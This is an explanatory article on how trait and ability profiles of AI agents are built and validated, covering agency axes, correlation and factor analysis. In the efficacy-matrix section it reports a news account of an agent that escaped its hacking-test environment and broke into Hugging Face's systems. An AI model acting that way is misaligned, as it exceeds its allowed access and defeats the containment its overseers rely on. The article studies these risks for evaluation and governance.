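# Trait and ability profiles of AI agents: how they are built, and whether they are reliable and valid

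## What a profile of an AI agent is

A profile of an AI agent is a set of scores, one for each of a few fixed axes such as reasoning, caution or autonomy. The agent is a language model (a neural network that produces text and that developers have trained to follow instructions) together with its harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory and lets it act. A profile resembles a psychologist's summary of a person's test results, with separate bars for verbal and spatial ability, or for extraversion and agreeableness. Each axis is named after a construct, the property the tester wants to measure. A test labelled "caution" may measure something else entirely, and much of the argument about profiles is over how to tell whether a test measures the construct it is named after.

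People profile AI agents for practical reasons. A buyer comparing two coding agents wants more than a ranking, because the agent that solves more problems may also delete files without asking. A company can look for the agent whose strengths suit a particular job. Regulators and safety teams may want different rules for different types of agent, such as closer supervision for those that work alone for hours. Developers whose chatbot has a recognisable manner need a way to describe it and to notice when an update has changed it.

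The idea of profiling an AI agent comes from human mental testing, which is more than a century old. Researchers applied it to computers early. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological testing applied to language models, cites a program that Evans wrote in 1964 to solve parts of intelligence tests. José Hernández-Orallo's survey *AI Evaluation* (2014) described a "universal psychometrics" for any cognitive system, whether artificial, biological or hybrid, single or collective. In *The Measure of All Minds* (2017), he treated living organisms as a special case of such systems, and he asked in the preface whether IQ tests are valid for arbitrary machines and how to measure an artificial personality. Those questions remain open. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) calls measuring all such systems at once "colossally difficult" and warns that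 simple adaptations of experiments from cognitive science will fail on AI.

### Building a profile

K is an invented agent that a small firm is considering for office work. The numbers for K and its rivals are also invented.

The firm first names the constructs it cares about, which are whether K can solve problems, whether K checks before doing something it cannot undo, and how far K gets without help. Each needs a definition precise enough for two people to agree on whether a given episode counts. "Caution" could mean asking permission, declining odd requests or hedging in conversation, and the firm defines it as asking permission before irreversible actions. Then the firm chooses its axes. It could have used ten, but it keeps only reasoning, caution and autonomy. Because it left out honesty, two agents that differ only in honesty will get identical profiles.

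Next, someone has to collect behaviour. K gets 100 reasoning problems with known answers. It gets 50 office tasks in which a careless step would delete a record or send a payment, with instructions that leave open whether to check first. It also gets a batch of long jobs, during which the firm counts the steps K completes between one request for help and the next. (A cheaper route is to give the agent a personality questionnaire and let it describe itself.)

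When several tests measure the same construct, there is a good argument for using them all. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that users care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it does on any particular mathematics test. Any one test may contain errors in its answer key or questions that the model saw in training, so many separate measurements should give a better estimate than one. Averaging the results reduces errors that differ from test to test, but it does not remove a flaw that all the tests share.

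Scoring turns the records into numbers. K solves 76 of the 100 problems, asks first in 35 of the 50 risky tasks (70%), and averages 20 steps between requests for help. These numbers have different units, so they cannot be compared directly. Normalisation puts them on a common scale, here by comparing K with a reference group of four other agents.

| Agent | Reasoning (% solved) | Caution (% asked first) | Autonomy (steps between requests) |
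|---|---|---|---|
| P | 63 | 94 | 9 |
| Q | 69 | 78 | 3 |
| R | 71 | 82 | 17 |
| S | 77 | 66 | 11 |
| Mean of the four | 70 | 80 | 10 |
| Standard deviation of the four | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| K | 76 | 70 | 20 |
| K, normalised | +1.2 | −1.0 | +2.0 |

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their mean. The four agents' reasoning scores are 7, 1, 1 and 7 points from the mean of 70. The squares of those distances average 25, so the standard deviation is the square root of 25, which is 5. K's score of 76 is 6 points above the mean, or 1.2 standard deviations. A different reference group would give K a different profile, even though K's behaviour would be the same.

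Finally, the firm draws K's three values as bars or a radar chart, or combines them. K's average of 0.73 puts it first, narrowly ahead of R at 0.60 and well ahead of the other three. This average is compensatory, meaning that strength on one axis makes up for weakness on another, so it hides the low caution score that the firm would most want to see before giving K access to payments. Even before averaging, a single score for a whole test discards what the responses to individual tasks could have shown, as a chapter of *The Measure of All Minds* notes.

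### Ability, propensity and degree of agency

K's profile mixes axes of different kinds. Reasoning is an ability, something a system can do when asked, while caution is a propensity, something it tends to do when free to choose. Ye and colleagues describe the same division in human testing, where cognitive tests measure speed and accuracy, with higher scores meaning better performance, and personality tests measure typical behaviour. Autonomy belongs to a third family, agency profiles, which grade how far a system acts on its own and over what range of goals. An agency score depends heavily on the harness. If the firm takes away K's tools, K's autonomy falls sharply, but the underlying model reasons as well as before.

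Ability and propensity need to be tested differently. To find out what K can do, a tester should help it do its best, with clear instructions and perhaps several attempts. The same help ruins a test of propensity. If the instructions tell K to confirm every payment, the score measures whether K follows instructions rather than whether it tends to confirm payments without being told.

More of a propensity is also not always better. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on tests of over-refusal, which means refusing harmless ones. A "caution" axis built only from refusals will therefore give top scores to some models that are simply unhelpful.

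Measuring a propensity cleanly also requires considering ability. If an agent sends a payment without asking because it failed to notice that the payment was irreversible, the test will record a failure of comprehension as recklessness.

### Reliability and construct validity

Most of the evidence about test scores comes as correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that expresses how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. At +1 the scores rise together along a straight line, at −1 one falls along a straight line as the other rises, and near 0 they have no straight-line relation. To compute it for the four agents in the table, we express each score as a distance from the mean of its set in standard deviations, multiply each agent's two values, and average the products. This gives .28 for reasoning and autonomy and −.96 for reasoning and caution, though four agents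 are far too few to conclude anything from either. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that goes along with variation in the other, so a correlation of .28 corresponds to only about 8 per cent.

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same score. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of language models in psychology, distinguishes three forms. Test–retest reliability is stability when the same system takes the same test again. Parallel-forms reliability is consistency across versions of a test that are worded differently but have the same meaning. Internal consistency is agreement among the items within one test. Construct validity, by contrast, is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the named construct.

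A score can easily be reliable without being valid. Suppose the firm had scored caution by counting warning phrases in K's replies, such as "please double-check this". It counts 18 per thousand words one week, 18 the next and 19 the week after. The measure is reliable, but K still pays invoices without asking anyone. The count measures a habit of phrasing, and repeating it would not reveal the mistake. That takes a different kind of measurement. Campbell and Fiske (1959) make roughly this distinction in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They define reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible, with many cases in between.

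### What counts as evidence of validity

The modern idea of construct validity goes back to *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which addresses the problem of testing for something that no single observation defines. In its example, a test correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Using the test only to predict sweating requires no interpretation of what it measures. But the claim that it measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because it might measure academic ambition instead. The test also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. This is the pattern one would expect if the test measured proneness to anxiety rather than academic ambition.

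Cronbach and Meehl called the system of laws that relates a construct to observations and to other constructs its nomological network. If the network is vague, so is the construct, and two people who mean different things by "aggressiveness" can disagree about whether a test measures it, even given the same evidence. Cronbach and Meehl also argued that researchers should say how far a test is valid, rather than simply call it valid. If a supposed creativity test correlates .40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity by definition excludes such knowledge, then at least 16 per cent of the test's reliable variation reflects something other than creativity.

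Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, later drew the various kinds of evidence into one framework and insisted that validity belongs to the meaning people give to scores, not to the test itself. Lin applies this to AI. A scale that works for humans does not stay valid just because a language model can produce plausible answers to it, since changing the respondent changes what the score could mean.

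Some of the evidence comes from the test's content. K's 50 risky tasks cover only payments and deletions, not passing on private information, so the test covers only part of what most people would call caution. Messick called this construct underrepresentation. The opposite fault, construct-irrelevant variance, occurs when a test also measures something it isn't meant to, as when a history exam is so wordy that it partly measures reading. A reasoning test that rejects correct answers for a misplaced bracket has the same defect. One way to catch this is to watch how the test-taker arrives at its answers.

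The internal structure of a test also matters, though people often misread it. If dominance is one general tendency, answers to questions about dominance should correlate with one another. But Cronbach and Meehl warned that high internal consistency may lower validity. If the firm had written its 50 tasks as rewordings of one invoice, K's results would have agreed almost perfectly with one another, but the test would have covered very little.

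Another test is whether a measure agrees with other measures, for which Campbell and Fiske required two kinds of evidence. Different methods of measuring one trait should agree (convergent evidence), and measures of different traits should not agree too much (discriminant evidence). Their reanalysis of a 1934 study of schoolchildren found little of either kind. Classmates' ratings of a child's courtesy and honesty correlated .74, nearly as high as the reliability of either rating. Their ratings of courtesy correlated only .13 with courtesy on a word-association test. The ratings probably reflect the children's general reputation more than the separate traits.

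Desai and colleagues adapted this reasoning to AI benchmarks, keeping 48 of their 56 after checks on data quality. Model rankings on reasoning benchmarks correlated about as well with rankings on knowledge benchmarks as with those on other reasoning benchmarks, which is evidence against giving reasoning and knowledge separate axes in a profile. Benchmarks with the same safety label often agreed only weakly. In a regression predicting agreement between pairs of benchmarks, the coefficient for a shared scoring format was about twice that for a shared concept (.275 and .138).

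For example, BBQ, a test of social bias, has an item in which Maria and John go to the gym together and the model must answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. However, they did not control for general ability, which may raise scores on many tests at once. They also do not treat weak agreement among safety benchmarks as proof that the benchmarks are badly built, since "bias" may cover several distinct things.

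The most direct evidence that a propensity score is valid is that it predicts behaviour. K's caution score, for example, should match what K does in its first month at the firm. The independent measure that the score is checked against is called the criterion, and it can be faulty too. If the supervisor who rates K's caution sees only the mistakes that customers complain about, a poor match may reflect a flaw in the supervisor's rating. Sometimes a test turns out to be better than its original criterion. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer, which people first trusted because it agreed with their sense of hot and cold, and later trusted over that sense.

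Messick's account of validity also includes the consequences of using a score. He distinguished harm that follows from an accurate measurement, which is a policy problem, from harm that occurs because the test missed part of the construct or measured something irrelevant. If the firm's supplier trains K to score higher on the caution test, and K starts asking permission to open every email, the harm is of the second kind.

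Many benchmarks for language models are published without evidence of any of these kinds. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched the proceedings of six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences up to 2024, and 29 expert reviewers read the 445 articles that introduced such a benchmark. Of these, 53.4% presented some evidence of construct validity. Even an argument that the design better captured what users want could count as evidence. Only 35.2% of the articles compared their results with another benchmark of a similar phenomenon. Most articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but close to half of those definitions were contested.

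The review's percentages are approximate because its own coding wasn't very reliable. On the 46 articles that two reviewers coded, their agreement beyond chance averaged .52, where 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Still, it found that only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, which is too low to be easily explained by error. Readers of the other articles can't tell from them whether a gap between two models would appear again in a second run.

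## Axes chosen by theory or judgement

The firm that tested K picked its three axes by asking what mattered in its own office. Most published schemes for describing AI agents start in a similar way: their designers read definitions of agency, theories of cognition or reports of failures, decide which properties matter, and describe what low and high scores would look like. Other designers collect many scores first and use a statistical procedure to find the axes. Some schemes based on judgement list abilities, such as Google DeepMind's ten cognitive faculties and the ten domains of one proposed score for artificial general intelligence. Others describe how an agent acts, which is harder to score because there is often no answer key.

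### Four axes of agency

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) proposed an "agentic profile" for use in governance, which describes each agent on four axes. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction. Efficacy is the capacity to perceive an environment and change it. Goal complexity is how complicated a goal the agent can pursue, and generality is the range of tasks and settings in which it works well. Existing rules tend to sort AI systems by overall risk or sector, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that regulators also need to know which properties of an agent create the risk.

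To find the axes, they compared seven computer science definitions of an agent, published between 1995 and 2024, and looked for shared elements. This left plenty of room for judgement. They acknowledge that not every definition makes generality explicit. They find goal-directed behaviour in all seven, but the words they quote from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook mention no goal, only an agent acting on its environment through effectors.

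Each axis has six levels, from 0 to 5. The table paraphrases three of the scales. The "principal" is whoever directs the agent, usually a person or group.

| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | No goal | No task in any domain |
| 1 | Automates one task, with direct oversight of the rest | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One task, such as a single game |
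| 2 | Automates a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take over | One goal that needs a more complex sequence of actions | A set of closely related tasks |
| 3 | Does most tasks alone but needs input on critical decisions | Breaks a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Several domains that call on different cognitive abilities |
| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them | Balances and sequences many subgoals, some of them hard | Most domains of human cognitive work |
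| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight | Generates its own goals and interprets vague ones | Every human cognitive task |

The autonomy scale adapts the Society of Automotive Engineers' six levels for self-driving cars, though the levels do not match exactly. The driver must be ready to take control at level 3 of the car scale, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put that requirement at level 2.

Their autonomy levels also combine the amount of supervision with the number of tasks, so a rating depends on what counts as a task. A robot vacuum cleaner could be rated level 1 because it automates one household task, or level 4 because it does the whole job without help in an ordinary flat.

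### How the efficacy matrix works

The efficacy level comes from two separate judgements. One is how much the agent can change its environment: not at all (observation only), in limited ways (constrained), substantially and lastingly (intermediate), or almost completely (comprehensive). The other is what kind of environment it acts in. A simulated environment has controlled boundaries, and its operators can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the real world only through people who act on its output. In a physical environment, it moves or alters objects itself, and the results may be irreversible. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel then read the level off a matrix:

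| Causal impact | Physical | Mediated | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |
| Constrained | E.3 | E.2 | E.1 |
| Intermediate | E.4 | E.3 | E.2 |
| Comprehensive | E.5 | E.4 | E.3 |

If constrained, intermediate and comprehensive impact count as 1, 2 and 3, and simulated, mediated and physical environments count as 0, 1 and 2, then every level below the top row of the matrix is the sum of its two numbers. One step towards the physical world therefore raises the level as much as one step up in impact. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not defend this equal weighting, and they say that the relative weights of the environments may need adjusting for particular uses.

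Because of the addition, level E.3 covers three quite different cases: a program with nearly full control of a simulated economy, a chatbot whose advice leads a hospital to reorganise its wards for good, and a robot arm that can make only a few movements. A reset would undo any damage the program did, but the arm could break someone's wrist. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think basic controls may be enough for agents confined to simulations, but they call for comprehensive safety measures and impact assessments where an agent acts on the physical world. A regulator who sees only "E.3" can't tell which advice applies. Reporting the row and column along with the level would solve this with little extra work.

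Some agents fit none of the three columns. When K pays an invoice, it does so without going through a person, so its environment is not mediated in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's sense. The environment is not simulated either, and K touches no physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have the same difficulty classifying a language model that can operate a computer. They describe it as acting mainly through a mediated environment but with some capacity to act more directly. Much of people's worry about office agents is about direct digital actions like K's payment.

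The matrix also depends on closed environments staying closed. An agent in a sealed test environment can rate no higher than E.3, however capable it is. FedScoop's *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys* recounts that in July 2026 an agent undergoing an internal test of its hacking ability escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A rating based on the intended environment would have been too low before the escape, when it mattered most. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that safety researchers worry about such escapes, but the level does not account for them.

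Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest "empowerment" as a firmer measure of causal impact. It is the extent to which an agent's actions can influence what it later senses. On a scale from 0 to 1, values above 0 and below 0.33 would count as constrained, values from 0.33 to 0.67 as intermediate, and higher values as comprehensive. These cut-offs just divide the range into thirds, and they do not calculate empowerment for any of the systems they rate.

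### Why the levels do not add up

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated four systems: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot without tools; Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with tools for tasks such as controlling a web browser; and a Waymo self-driving car. AlphaGo gets level 3 for autonomy because it chooses its moves alone, but people start and end the games and deal with technical faults. ChatGPT-3.5 gets level 2 because a user must start each task and check the result. The Waymo car gets level 4 because it drives without human control but may ask for help in unusual situations.

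Kasirzadeh and Gabriel never add the levels together. The last two columns of the table only show what would happen if someone did.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Total, equal steps | Total, revalued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5.5 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 13 | 14.5 |
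| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 14 | 13 |

The levels form an ordinal scale, which gives an order but no distances. Level 4 means more autonomy than level 3, and level 3 means more than level 2, but the definitions do not make the two steps equal.

Adding the levels assumes that the steps between them are equal, and puts Waymo ahead of Claude by 14 to 13. Giving levels 0 to 5 the values 0, 0.5, 1, 3.5, 4 and 5 would also be consistent with the definitions, because it keeps the levels in the same order. With these values, Claude's levels of 3, 3, 4 and 3 total 14.5 (3.5 + 3.5 + 4 + 3.5) and Waymo's levels of 4, 4, 4 and 2 total 13 (4 + 4 + 4 + 1), so Claude leads even though the ratings are the same.

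The reason is easy to see by comparing the two systems axis by axis. Waymo is one level higher on autonomy and on efficacy, they tie on goal complexity, and Claude is one level higher on generality. If *v*₂, *v*₃ and *v*₄ are the values of levels 2, 3 and 4, Waymo's lead is

2(*v*₄ − *v*₃) − (*v*₃ − *v*₂).

This is 2 − 1 = 1 with equal steps and 2(0.5) − 2.5 = −1.5 with the revalued levels. So the winner depends on whether the step from level 2 to level 3 is more than twice as large as the step from 3 to 4. The definitions don't establish whether it is, though on generality the step from 2 to 3 takes an agent from one family of related tasks to several kinds of cognitive work, which could well be the larger change.

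Claude matches or exceeds both AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 on every axis, and Waymo matches or exceeds AlphaGo on every axis, so these three results hold however far apart the levels on each axis are. The order within each of the other three pairs depends on the spacing chosen for each axis. A buyer or regulator can use all four axes without assuming distances between levels by relying only on comparisons where one system matches or exceeds the other on every axis, or by setting a minimum or maximum level on each axis.

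### Whether another rater would agree

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel explain each rating in a sentence or two. They do not report asking independent raters to score the systems, so their work does not show how often two people would choose the same level.

Their explanations suggest that raters would sometimes disagree. They put ChatGPT-3.5 at level 3 for goal complexity, a level that requires breaking a complex goal into subgoals. But they say that ChatGPT-3.5 lacks the reasoning to do this when goals are complex enough, so a stricter rater could choose level 2. They put AlphaGo's efficacy at level 1 because it can affect only the outcome of a game and cannot alter the rules of Go. Another rater might think that winning nearly every game amounts to more than constrained impact within a simulated world.

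Checking whether raters agree would take little effort. In an invented example, two raters each place ten of 20 agents at autonomy level 2 and the other ten at level 3, and they agree on 16. If they had assigned the levels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on about ten. That leaves ten possible agreements beyond chance, of which they achieved six, or .60. A low figure would show that the definitions need rewriting before anyone ties a legal duty to them.

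The measures of goal complexity that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest also may not agree with one another, so an agent's rating could depend on which one the tester chose. These measures include the number of steps a task takes compared with what people need, the length of the shortest description of the goal, and the computing resources needed to reach it. "Win this game of Go" is a short description of a goal that is very hard to achieve, whereas arranging a wedding takes pages to specify, though no single part of it may be difficult.

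Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the judgements in the efficacy matrix as heuristics made in advance, and say that each deployment needs its own closer analysis. They also stress that profiles change. Giving a model tools, memory or better reasoning can raise several levels at once, as can deploying it to hundreds of millions of users. They recommend regular reassessment for each deployment, and ask at what point an altered agent becomes a different one. Their examples do not isolate the effect of tools, because ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are different models. Isolating it would require rating the same model with and without tools.

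*Nature* published a revised version, *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance* (2026), on 12 August 2026. It kept the four axes and the four example systems. 凤凰网's *Google DeepMind团队Nature发文* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, describes more specific controls than the preprint did. Under these controls, highly autonomous agents would have action logs, built-in stopping conditions and an emergency shutdown, and agents with complex goals would attach a unique identifier to each action. The revised version also distinguishes goal complexity from generality. A system running the world's air traffic would pursue very complex goals in one domain, while a simple household assistant might do easy tasks in many.

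Kasirzadeh and Gabriel claim a little more for the framework in the revised abstract than in the preprint's. In the preprint, they write that profiles give readers an opportunity to develop approaches to governance, while in the revision they offer "guidance for effective AI governance". The evidence does not seem to have become stronger. 凤凰网 reports that the work is still conceptual, lacks usable quantitative measures, and leaves later research to check whether the levels are drawn finely enough. It also treats moderate control of a physical environment as comparable to high control of a simulated one, whereas the preprint rates them E.4 and E.3 respectively, so either the matrix changed or the news report simplified it.

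### Other lists of axes

Other researchers have chosen different axes. For example, *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025), which proposes legal limits on agents, uses preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence. Only independent operation has a close counterpart in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's list.

*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) aims to stop researchers from using "agent" for almost anything. To qualify as an agent, a system must measurably change its environment, pursue goals through several steps, and keep track of the state of its surroundings. Systems that qualify get a level (threshold, intermediate or advanced) on each of environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence, learning and adaptation, and autonomy. Simple chatbots don't qualify, so ChatGPT-3.5, which has a full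 profile under Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme, would probably have none under Bent's.

Bent's sample ratings depend heavily on the rater's judgement. She counts a standard robot vacuum cleaner as an agent although it cannot improve with experience, but excludes static expert systems, which apply fixed rules to a problem, partly because they cannot learn. Learning is not among her three entry tests. Bent calls the ratings purely illustrative and says that the field still needs quantitative measures. She answers the objection that five dimensions oversimplify complex systems by saying that researchers can add more.

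*Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) proposes a "Machine Mindprint", which is mostly a profile of propensities. Its eight dimensions are calibration (whether confidence matches accuracy), source integrity (whether the agent keeps evidence apart from inference and invention), suggestibility resistance, context stability, expressive alignment (whether emotional language is appropriate and not misleading), tool integrity, drift monitoring and distributional grounding. To test suggestibility, for example, a tester asks a factual question, then disagrees with the answer, claims authority or applies emotional pressure, and records when the agent gives way. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin want every score to come with a confidence interval, evidence of reliability and a statement of where it applies.

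The eight dimensions include different kinds of construct, though. Drift monitoring tracks whether the other seven scores change after an update, so it describes the stability of the profile. Distributional grounding checks how often names and other items occur in the agent's output, because unusual patterns may be a sign of fabrication. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin say that testers can include it in the tests of source integrity, so it looks more like a way to measure that dimension than a separate property.

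Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, score the complete record of an agent's run on a task from 0 to 1 on each of five criteria: context sensitivity, temporal continuity, multimodal coordination, adaptive interaction and metacognitive monitoring (the agent's tracking and control of its own reasoning). For each criterion, a tester changes something and watches the effect. For temporal continuity, the tester inserts facts that contradict later information. For multimodal coordination, the tester removes tools or types of input and checks whether the agent does better with the full set than with the best single one.

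Upreti and colleagues average each criterion over many tasks but keep the five results separate, because combining them would hide where an agent fails. They note that a low-scoring profile may be appropriate, since a program that summarises a document in one step has little need to revise its plans. Their main hypothesis is that agents with equal success rates can have different profiles, and that those differences predict different failures in use. They leave the benchmark that would test this to future work.

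A scale from 0 to 1 does not by itself have equal distances between scores, even though it looks more exact than six levels. If a score is simply the share of errors after which an agent changes its plan, an agent scoring .8 changes its plan twice as often after an error as one scoring .4. Temporal continuity, however, draws on several measures, including accurate recall, consistent commitments and noticing contradictions. Combining these into one number requires weights, and different weights would produce different distances between agents.

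### The same name for different things

These lists are less compatible than their shared vocabulary suggests. Autonomy is the clearest example. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define it as acting without external direction. Bent puts particular weight on handling errors and recovering from unexpected events. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, uses the word only for automation without a person in the loop. An agent that works unattended but stops at the first unfamiliar error would be autonomous in the Index's sense but score poorly on Bent's scale.

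Adaptation raises a similar problem. Bent places a document classifier that engineers periodically retrain on new data at the lowest level of learning and adaptation. Upreti and colleagues exclude such retraining from adaptive interaction, which covers only changes of strategy within a session, so the classifier would earn credit on Bent's axis but not on theirs.

The same construct can also appear under different names. Upreti and colleagues test adaptive interaction by giving an agent errors from its tools and checking whether it changes its plan. This is much closer to what Bent calls autonomy, which stresses error recovery, than to what she calls learning and adaptation. Bent's temporal coherence, Upreti and colleagues' temporal continuity and the Mindprint's context stability all concern keeping track of facts and commitments over time. Even these don't match exactly, because context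 stability also covers whether an agent describes its own abilities accurately, which Upreti and colleagues would count under metacognitive monitoring.

A researcher could use Campbell and Fiske's method to test whether axes with the same name measure the same thing, by scoring the same agents on all of these axes. If scores on Bent's autonomy axis correlated more strongly with scores on adaptive interaction than with scores on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy axis, anyone who compared profiles by matching the names of their axes would be matching the wrong axes.

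### The case for choosing axes by purpose

An axis can be useful without matching a real division in nature. Large differences in weight make boxing matches unfair, so the sport has weight classes, although the limits between them are not natural boundaries. Officials need only sensible limits and working scales. Levels of agency could be useful for oversight in the same way.

A FedScoop commentary, for example, describes three levels of AI for US federal agencies. The lowest level covers AI that reads approved information and suggests what to do. The middle level covers agents that can take reversible actions in a restricted environment, with short-lived credentials and full logs. The top level covers agents that can run code in live systems, communicate externally without review or alter important records. These agents would first need independent testing and continuous monitoring. An inspector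 can establish most of this by checking an agent's credentials and permissions, without inferring a hidden trait.

Each of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's axes similarly bears on a practical question. Autonomy affects how closely someone must watch an agent, and efficacy affects how much harm it could do. Goal complexity affects how hard it is to verify that the agent is doing what people intended, and generality affects whether one sector's rules are enough. These are good reasons to keep the axes separate rather than add them up, since people couldn't use a total of 13 or 14 to settle any of the four questions.

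Axes chosen for a purpose still need to be tested. Two inspectors have to assign an agent the same level, and the level has to be a good guide to the controls the agent needs. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* proposes insurance priced according to agency, which would provide one such test. An insurer could set the premium for each level from the claims it received, without assuming that the steps between levels were equal. If agents at levels 3 and 4 cost the insurer the same, it would have little reason to charge different premiums for them.

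## Axes found by factor analysis

Researchers can give many AI systems many tests and derive the axes from the scores, rather than choosing them in advance. The usual method is factor analysis, which explains the correlations among the scores by a few unobserved variables, called factors. Psychologists developed it to study people. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a general factor underlies performance on all of them. Factor analysis of AI systems uses models and benchmarks in place of people and mental tests.

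Factor analysis removes some of the judgement from choosing axes, but someone still has to choose the tests, and factors can come only from those tests. For example, a collection with no test of caution will never produce a caution axis.

### How the method works

Suppose a researcher runs many models on four benchmarks (the example and its numbers are invented). The researcher standardises the scores on each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then calculates the correlation between every pair of benchmarks.

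| | Algebra | Geometry | Summaries | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 1 | .64 | 0 | 0 |
| Geometry | .64 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Summaries | 0 | 0 | 1 | .64 |
| Letters | 0 | 0 | .64 | 1 |

Factor analysis treats each standardised score *z* as a weighted sum of factors plus a part specific to that benchmark. With two factors,

*z* = λ₁*f*₁ + λ₂*f*₂ + *e*.

Here *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the model's scores on the two factors, which are the same for every benchmark. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are the benchmark's loadings, which are the same for every model. The specific part, *e*, covers chance and anything peculiar to the benchmark, such as confusing wording.

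Factor analysis assumes that the specific parts of different benchmarks are uncorrelated, so any correlation between two benchmarks has to come from the factors. If the factors are uncorrelated, we get the correlation by multiplying the two benchmarks' loadings on each factor and adding the products. Loadings of (0.8, 0) for algebra and geometry and (0, 0.8) for summaries and letters reproduce the table exactly. Algebra and geometry correlate 0.8 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = .64, while algebra and summaries correlate 0.8 × 0 + 0 × 0.8 = 0. The factors explain 64% of the variance of each benchmark (the sum of its squared loadings), and the other 36% is specific.

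Principal component analysis, a related method, has no separate term for variation specific to a single benchmark. As Kearns points out, using it amounts to assuming that benchmarks have no quirks of their own, so any quirks they do have end up in the ability estimates.

The researcher also has to decide how many factors to keep. The program finds the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most, then the combination with the most remaining variation, and so on. The variation along each combination is its eigenvalue. The eigenvalues of four standardised benchmarks always add up to 4, and here they are 1.64, 1.64, 0.36 and 0.36. Kaiser's rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, because a factor below that accounts for less variation than a single benchmark. In this example it keeps two.

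However, random scores also produce some eigenvalues above 1, especially when there are few models and many benchmarks. Parallel analysis accounts for this by generating many sets of random scores for the same number of models and benchmarks. The researcher keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than nearly all the corresponding random ones.

### Rotation and naming

The correlations do not determine where the axes should go. If we rotate the two factors in the example by 45 degrees, the loadings change as follows.

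| Benchmark | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 1, turned | Factor 2, turned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Geometry | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Summaries | 0 | 0.8 | −0.57 | 0.57 |
| Letters | 0 | 0.8 | −0.57 | 0.57 |

Both sets of loadings imply the same correlations. After the rotation, algebra and geometry correlate .32 + .32 = .64, and algebra and summaries correlate −.32 + .32 = 0. But the two sets give the same model very different profiles. The original factors look like mathematics and writing. After the rotation, every test loads positively on factor 2, which most people would call general ability, and factor 1 contrasts mathematics with writing. A model that scored 2 on mathematics and 0 on writing now scores about 1.4 on general ability and 1.4 on the contrast, in favour of mathematics. We could not find out which description is right by collecting more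 data of the same kind.

Researchers therefore use a rule to choose a rotation. Varimax, a common one, keeps the factors uncorrelated and favors factors that each load heavily on a few benchmarks and hardly at all on the rest. Oblique rotations, such as oblimin, allow the factors to correlate.

Naming the factors also takes judgement. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) ran 60 language models on 44 tasks and used varimax to obtain eight factors, which they call skills. To name each factor, they showed language models descriptions of the tasks with the largest loadings on it, asked for suggestions, and refined them. Some of the names fit well. For example, the factor for comprehension of long documents has loadings between .79 and .88 on eight tests of reading and summarising.

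The factor for social and ethical judgement is much less well supported. Its largest positive loading is .38, on a test of recognising toxic comments, so the factor explains only about 14% of the variance in that test. The next largest is .33, on a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. Maimon and colleagues found that language models named the factors consistently across different prompts and models, but this shows only that language models interpret the same list of tasks in the same way.

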